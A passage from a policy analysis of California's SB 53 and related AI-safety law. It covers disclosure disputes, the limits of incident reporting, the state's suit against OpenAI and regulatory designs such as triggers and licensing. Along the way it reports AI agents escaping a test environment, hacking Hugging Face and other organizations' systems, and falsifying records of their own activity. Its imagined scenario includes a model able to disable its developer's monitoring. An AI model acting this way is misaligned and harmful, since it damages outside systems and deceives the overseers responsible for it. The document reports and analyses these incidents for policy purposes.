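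OpenAI might answer that it assigned the tiers and kept them private. But SB 53 also requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each release, and loss of control is one of the risks the statute names. If the watchdog has described the documents correctly, the state seems to have a much easier case here than in February's dispute over ambiguous wording.

Google's dispute was about what counts as a new model. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new abilities. In February it released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied to the update, then that Google had also run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep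 Think users had already been using that model.

All of these accusations come from one watchdog that campaigns on the issue, and the companies dispute some of them. But an outsider could make them with little effort, because the companies had published both their promises and their test results. No public record shows that California has fined anyone over them. Even the maximum fines for three violations would cost OpenAI only $3 million, and Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion.

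### The incidents that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped one of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. These incidents were the first real test of SB 53's incident reporting. On 10 August an Office of Emergency Services official told a California Assembly hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

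The office's reading is defensible. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the hack hurt nobody. But the state could have argued that the fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, applied. The agents had falsified some records of their own activity, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably didn't cover a test of hacking. It would have been harder to show that the agents materially raised the risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it.

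A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every hacking incident at an AI company. That is fair as a general rule, but this incident involved a loss of control, one of the dangers the law was written to address. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press had already listed the weakened duty to report hacking among the main problems with the bill. New York and Illinois have a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it wouldn't have helped because their laws use almost the same definitions.

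Under a broader definition, the state might have had some warning. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Reuters later tied its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If OpenAI had known about the hijacking in May and had been obliged to report it within 15 days, officials would have heard about it by mid-June. They couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, but the attorney general could have started asking questions.

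The public learned only what OpenAI chose to reveal. The company let two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but only for 18 days in June and July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Illinois auditors will at least have a legal right to unredacted documents.

OpenAI now says that SB 53 doesn't cover enough of the development process. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes the head of an AI company who warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but thought the protections might be necessary anyway.

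### Reports that the public can't see

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports California has received. The first yearly summary isn't due until 2027, when the attorney general must also start producing one on whistleblower reports, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first summary lists no incidents, that could mean none qualified or that companies didn't report them.

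An incident report might not contain much. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require a cause or a plan to prevent a repeat.

The confidential summaries on internal use could be more valuable, because they cover models the public hasn't seen. But Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what the summaries must include about internal use. They suggest that developers disclose, for instance, how long their models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company could leave both out and still comply. Some of this information would help competitors, so Charnock and colleagues propose that developers share the sensitive parts only with regulators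 or trusted outsiders.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, and the title page of his complaint cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

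SB 53 could still play some part. The unfair competition law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 forbids similar conduct when it involves a published framework or a statement about catastrophic risk.

He may have led with older laws because of the remedies they offer. SB 53 lets him seek fines, but in this suit he is also asking the court for an injunction and for abatement of the nuisance, which could change how OpenAI tests its models. If he wins, California will have gained more control over a frontier developer through an 1872 nuisance statute than its frontier AI law provides. The suit also weakens the claim that the state is powerless in an emergency, though a court case is a slow way to handle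 one.

The complaint also indicates how little the state knew. The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. If his allegations are accurate, the state learned the number only after a public scandal and an investigation, and still lacks the details. A law meant to give the government evidence about AI risks should have supplied some of this information earlier.

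### Deadlines and the pace of AI

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it rated "High" for hacking. By August it had said its next major model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale, which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework only once a year, so a company's models could go from "High" to "Critical" between reviews. The public summary of incidents is also yearly, and Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. But other duties depend on events, so they apply more often when development speeds up. A developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, however soon it follows the last one, and must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days.

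Incident-reporting deadlines that are short by government standards are still long compared with how fast an AI agent can act. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Even a one-hour deadline wouldn't have stopped that attack, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and reports can only help prevent later incidents.

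Legislatures are even slower. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and SB 53, the weaker bill that followed it, took effect 23 months later. California moved faster after the Hugging Face attack, with a hearing in August and the governor's recommendations in November. But if the bill promised for January 2027 follows SB 53's calendar, it will be signed in September and take effect on 1 January 2028. That would be about 18 months after the attack, three times as long as OpenAI took to go from "High" to "Critical". Legislators could speed this up with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

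### Would a stronger law have been possible?

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI hack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Calvin thinks California could have been working on mandatory audits by now. These claims are plausible, but the governor vetoed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California had written to him opposing it and calling its concerns "hypothetical", and two of them said after the hack that they didn't regret their opposition. In 2025, SB 53's supporters had a choice between a weak law and probably no law. Wiener was still praising SB 53 as a good national standard in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

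The weak law also has some benefits that require little from regulators. It protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, and those who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the National Law Review. Nobody can yet say how many employees have come forward. Outsiders can also use the published frameworks to hold companies to their commitments, at least publicly, as the Midas Project has done with its complaints.

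Short timelines also count against some of the stronger alternatives. OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation includes outside audits and evaluations for severe risks, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that these audits and evaluations require methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist and will take years to develop. If Congress passed an audit requirement now, it might produce little more than paperwork until 2028 or 2029. Dean Ball has argued that lawmakers have a reason not to write detailed standards at all because the technology is changing so fast. The Carnegie Endowment says that acting early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people unprotected, and it recommends gathering evidence first. But it also says that SB 53 should not be the last step, and that California needs better incident reporting, stronger evaluation and a plan for AI systems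 that automate AI research.

Someone who expects powerful AI within three years could still reject this reply, because evidence is useful only if there is time to act on it, and emergency powers take less preparation than an audit industry. But to know when to use those powers, officials would need better reports than SB 53 has produced so far.

| Complaint | If powerful AI is decades away | If it is a few years away |
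|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies what companies claim | Valid, but auditors have time to learn the work | Valid, and auditors may not be ready in time |
| Companies set their own standards | Valid, but lawmakers can learn from the best frameworks | Valid, and companies may write the only rules for the most dangerous models |
| A company need not reduce a risk beyond what it promised | Valid | Valid |
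| Losses of control that hurt nobody go unreported | Valid, but later incidents give lawmakers time to fix it | Valid, and the missed warnings may be the only ones |
| Reviews and public summaries come once a year | Minor | Serious |
| Officials can't act in an emergency | Lawmakers could add a power after a first scare | The first scare might come too late |

The first four complaints hold on any timeline, because a false safety claim is no easier to detect when progress is slow. The last two depend heavily on timelines. Over several decades, Congress tightened securities disclosure laws in response to some of the crashes and frauds that occurred. People who expect AI to develop slowly can hope AI laws will improve the same way, but those who expect powerful AI soon think the first disaster may be too large to learn from.

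## Can one law answer both complaints?

Both complaints about transparency laws can be true. SB 53 may do too little about the dangers of 2027 and still make a licensing law easier to pass in 2030. A law that answered both complaints would have to help officials more now and make it harder for anyone to turn that help into a licensing system.

Accelerationists fear licensing and some safety advocates hope for it, so they disagree about what counts as a good result. The value of a transparency law therefore depends on whether licensing would do good and on how soon powerful AI arrives.

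| | Licensing would do more harm than good | Licensing would do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is a few years away | Some value. Informed officials may react less drastically to a scare, but they also have a definition and an office to build on | Little value alone, because reports can't stop a release. It gives a later license a head start, but does harm if legislators think it is enough |
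| Powerful AI is decades away | Good value if reports stay cheap. Years of evidence may show that nobody needs a license, but small amendments also have years to build up | Most value. Officials have time to learn what to test before they decide who may release a model |

Many accelerationists would put themselves on the left of the table without choosing a row. *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the row matters. They think the case for leaving AI alone usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become transformative, and that no government would leave AI unregulated if it became as important to the military as nuclear fission. If they are right, an accelerationist who expects powerful AI soon should expect some government control whatever the states do, and has a reason to want competent officials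 in charge of it.

### The case for gathering evidence first

Disclosure could serve both camps if it lets officials learn about the dangers before they choose heavier rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this kind of "evidence-generating policy" to California in 2025. They favored a system for reporting harms from AI, partly because the reports could show that existing agencies already have the powers to deal with some of them. The reports could therefore show that no new power is needed, or support one by revealing harms that no agency can address. Bommasani and colleagues also counted simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, so officials wouldn't have to wait for people to get hurt.

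Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on hiring experts, testing models and building secure ways to share information. They think a 5% chance that the money helps would be enough to justify the spending. The burden on companies would be small. By their account, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Audits would come next, which they consider only slightly more burdensome.

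Bullock made a similar argument to Congress in July 2026. He said AI may have extremely serious implications for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because no state has comparable staff or legal authority. But the federal government can't acquire the skill in a few months. He therefore saw some value in passing a federal framework even under a commerce secretary who seemed skeptical of AI safety, since the legal powers would already exist if the politics changed.

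Someone who expects powerful AI in two years has a reason to start building an agency now, but the work takes years and the agency won't be ready in time. By then it might at least have a small staff who know the models and a secure way to receive test results.

Accelerationists have their own reason to want good reports. The Reason Foundation noted that SB 53 requires quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed. It warned that such filings could obscure the real risks, and that legislators might then turn to "heavier tools".

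### Does capacity make licensing cheap?

The objector's answer is Volokh's cost mechanism, in which the staff and files that a reporting law creates make a later licensing system cheaper to set up. *Radical Optionality* discusses this objection under the heading "Giving the Government a Hammer" and concedes that abuse can't be ruled out. It replies that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies, and that the measures it recommends give officials information, not weighty powers over companies. The second reply is stronger, because White House supervision would have been no protection in June 2026, when the administration itself forced Anthropic's models off the market.

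Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has a different worry about capacity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint". Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose business to AI, and they could lobby a single agency to slow it or require a licensed professional to check its work. Pressure for control could then come from people with no interest in catastrophic risk.

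He also describes how the Biden administration's controls on chip exports grew from limits on a narrow range of products for China in October 2022. Within about two years, as buyers found ways around them, the controls had expanded to cover advanced chips, large data centers and frontier models around the world. But these rules restricted sales from the start, so while they are an example of one control leading to another, they don't show disclosure leading to control.

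Ball describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency behind those rules, as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. Fourteen months later it took two frontier models off the market with a letter, which is also evidence against the objection. An agency needs very little capacity to stop a model but a lot to judge one, so keeping agencies ignorant won't prevent bans and may make them cruder. The objector can still reply that a permanent licensing system, unlike a letter, needs an office and a staff.

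A legislature can, however, give officials knowledge of frontier models without giving them legal authority to refuse a release. People who understand the models are useful under any rule, even if the government decides to do nothing, while the authority is useful only for control. Most measures that might satisfy both camps supply the knowledge while limiting or delaying the authority.

### Limits on the agency's own rules

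A legislature can forbid an agency from writing rules or limit its rules to certain subjects. Ball would deny the government body in his plan broad rulemaking power, to keep its mission from growing. Bullock thinks rulemaking is the best part of a federal law. Without rules on minimum quality, he argues, even a framework as thin as xAI's complies with SB 53. A complete ban on rulemaking would therefore reassure accelerationists but weaken the law.

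Fixed definitions also go out of date, as SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs would have. *Radical Optionality* points out that months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. An agency could have changed the figure quickly, but California's legislature would have had to pass another bill.

A compromise would let the agency decide what reports must contain and update the definitions, but forbid it to make any release depend on its approval. New York's office could then demand fuller disclosure statements, but it couldn't treat a statement as incomplete because it disapproved of the answers. A later legislature could repeal the ban, but it would have to do so openly. A president could leave the ban in place and use another statute, as the administration did ten days after its June 2026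 order ruled out licensing.

### Federal law as a ceiling or a floor

A federal law can be a ceiling, which prevents states from adding stricter rules on the same subject, or a floor, which lets them. Accelerationists mostly want a ceiling, because it stops strict rules from spreading between states. Safety advocates have good reason to prefer a floor, since states can act when Congress doesn't, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

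A ceiling is risky if the federal rules aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws years before the federal government has working methods for evaluating models, leaving nothing in force. *Radical Optionality* recommends that Congress settle the federal rule on a subject first, then displace only the state rules on that subject. A statute could enforce that sequence by keeping state reporting duties in effect until the federal agency had issued its own rules and received its first reports.

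Even then, a president could leave the federal duties unenforced while the ceiling kept states from stepping in. A floor is easier to undo, because Congress can turn it into a ceiling by adding one clause. A ceiling also protects accelerationists less than it seems to, because it stops states such as California and New York from requiring licenses, but a later Congress could still require them nationwide with one law.

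### Covering companies instead of models

The state laws start with the computing used to train a model, while Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would start with the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

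They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used less computing than SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a law that applied only to models above that threshold would have missed it. A law that applied to large developers would have covered everything OpenAI built. It could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as the theft of a training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. And it could require reports at regular intervals, so nobody would have to argue about whether an update counts as a new model, as Google and its critics did over Deep Think.

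This approach helps with both complaints, because small firms stay exempt and safety rules can cover what a large company does in-house. But it doesn't limit how strict those rules become. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could allow anything from disclosure duties to the constant inspections and site licenses used for nuclear power. Licensing a whole company would also be more drastic than licensing a model, because losing the license could stop all the company's work. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would miss dangerous systems if smaller firms became able to build them. A legislature could then cover those firms by lowering the $1 billion threshold, which is how Chilson expected coverage to grow.

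### Private overseers

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private overseers, which would compete for AI developers as clients. A developer could choose to join one, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model couldn't sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If an overseer ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license and all its clients would lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax overseers.

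Accelerationists get a voluntary system, and safety advocates get outside standards and someone to check that companies meet them. But a company that cared little about safety could stay out. Protection from lawsuits also removes one reason to be careful, although Ball suggests that the protection could end at a limit such as $500 million of property damage. The plan would also need a capable state. Winter and Bullock, who like the general idea, point out that a government office would still have to license and supervise the overseers.

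A legislature could easily undo the voluntary part by making certification a condition of release, which would turn the private bodies into licensing agencies. The FRONTIER Act already goes part of the way, since it would require the biggest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A president who appointed friendly commissioners could also pressure an overseer by threatening its license.

### Courts and the Constitution

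Letting developers challenge an agency's orders in court limits its power to block models without removing that power. A judge can examine the agency's evidence and sometimes its motives. The digital rights group EFF and its allies argued in a court brief that the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic to punish an uncooperative company, which would violate the First Amendment. Review has to be quick to be useful, so a statute could require the agency to prove its case within days of an order. It could also require the agency to go to court before acting, but a dangerous model might then spread while the judge considered the case.

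A president can avoid review by asking instead of ordering. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it had no formal order to appeal.

The Constitution restricts licensing whether or not a statute does. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support licensing for dangerous models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles. They note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. They expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because people read and discuss them, but not model weights, which only instruct a machine. Courts would probably also protect text that people produce with a model.

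If the First Amendment applies, a license to release a model is a prior restraint, which means that someone needs official permission before speaking. Courts can accept a licensing scheme of this kind if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

These safeguards would remove much of what makes a license different from a power to block. Officials couldn't stop a release by doing nothing, and a developer wouldn't have to prove that its model was safe. But if courts decided that safety tests regulate how a model reaches the public and not what it can output, the government could license models without these safeguards. If courts instead saw the tests as aimed at particular content, such as instructions for a bioweapon, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly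 tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could do that for bioweapons, though some judges might find loss of control too speculative.

They also conclude that federal agencies would need a new statute from Congress before they could license models. Courts are reluctant to find a power of such economic and political importance in vague wording. This is a real barrier to federal agencies turning a reporting duty into a license, but the doctrine doesn't bind state agencies, so it wouldn't restrain New York's office.

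No ordinary law can repeal these limits, although later judges can read them differently. That makes them the most durable protection for accelerationists, but they can block light rules as well as heavy ones. According to Lawfare, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, as unconstitutional. A court could strike down a disclosure duty because it compels speech and still uphold a carefully written licensing requirement.

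### Expiry dates and triggers

Opponents normally have to win a vote to repeal a law, but if it has an expiry date, they only have to prevent its renewal. This helps accelerationists, but a safety law might lapse just when the danger is greatest. Lawmakers could put an expiry date only on the power to block and make the reporting duties permanent.

However, renewal can become routine. For example, one of the 45 sections of the Great American AI Act would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was about to expire. A renewal bill also gives legislators a chance to add stricter terms.

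With a trigger, the legislature passes a strict duty now, but the duty takes effect only if an event named in the law happens. Accelerationists avoid the burden while the danger remains hypothetical, and safety advocates don't have to win another vote in an emergency. Winter and Bullock list such if-then rules among the ways to keep regulation flexible.

The triggering event is hard to choose. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to companies whose models have dangerous abilities, developers will have a reason not to look for them. The Institute for Security and Technology says there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development. Capabilities also arrive quickly. A trigger set at OpenAI's top level for hacking would have gone off by August 2026, before any bill promised for January could pass. Incidents are easier to recognize,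 and victims can report them, but a trigger based on incidents goes off only after something has gone wrong.

A later legislature can lower the trigger, and a president can refuse to admit that the event has happened. The law is harder to evade if the duty starts without needing an official declaration.

### One trigger clause, two futures

Suppose Congress passes this imaginary clause, which takes effect on 1 January 2028:

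1. If a large developer's model breaks into computers outside the company, the developer must report it within 72 hours of finding out.
2. For the next twelve months, that developer must give a federal agency 30 days' notice, with test results, before it releases a new model or begins using one widely in-house.
3. The agency can extend the wait only by proving to a court, within those 30 days, that the model poses a serious danger of mass harm. An order lasts up to 90 days, and the agency needs new evidence for another.
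4. Parts 2 and 3 expire on 1 January 2033.

The clause covers in-house use because a rule about releases alone could backfire. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use their own models. She said barriers to release would also lengthen the time before outside experts can examine those models.

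In the short-timeline case, a company learns on 10 March 2028 that its AI agents have broken into a supplier's network. On 13 March, it reports the break-in and gives notice of a new model it had planned to release on 1 April. The earliest lawful release date is now 12 April. Government testers find that the model can disable the company's monitoring and help plan an attack on a power grid. On 12 April, a judge blocks the release until 11 July. The clause has delayed the model by 101 days, whereas under SB 53 the company could have released it on 1 April.

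A safety advocate would still find this too weak, because a rival that has had no break-in could release an equally dangerous model in May. Congress could close that gap by making one break-in start the notice period for every large developer, but that would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

An accelerationist would worry about frequent break-ins. If each of five large developers had one a year, all of them would have to give 30 days' notice before releasing a model almost permanently. If each released four models a year, the agency would review 20. The country would then have a standing waiting period, even though nobody had voted that year to start one. But developers could still lawfully release a model after 30 days if the agency did nothing, so they would not need a license.

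In the long-timeline case, progress slows and no model breaks into anything before 2033. The companies file their ordinary reports, the notice rule expires unused, and accelerationists lose very little. If the danger appears in 2036, safety advocates will have to win the vote again, but Congress will have years of reports to work from.

The rule would be harder to defend after a trivial incident. Suppose that in 2030 an agent guesses the password to another company's test server and does no damage. Its developer would have to give notice for a year. It could avoid most delays by giving notice while it finishes its own tests, but the rule would still be out of proportion to the event. Congress could require that a break-in cause injury or serious damage, but a similar condition helped keep the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53.

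A later Congress could turn the clause into a license by deleting the trigger and changing "30 days" to "until the agency approves". A president could undermine it without Congress, either by never asking a court to block a model or by using export law to avoid the court. To prevent that use of export law, Congress would have to make this procedure the only way for a federal official to stop a model, as the FRONTIER Act would do for imminent catastrophic risks.
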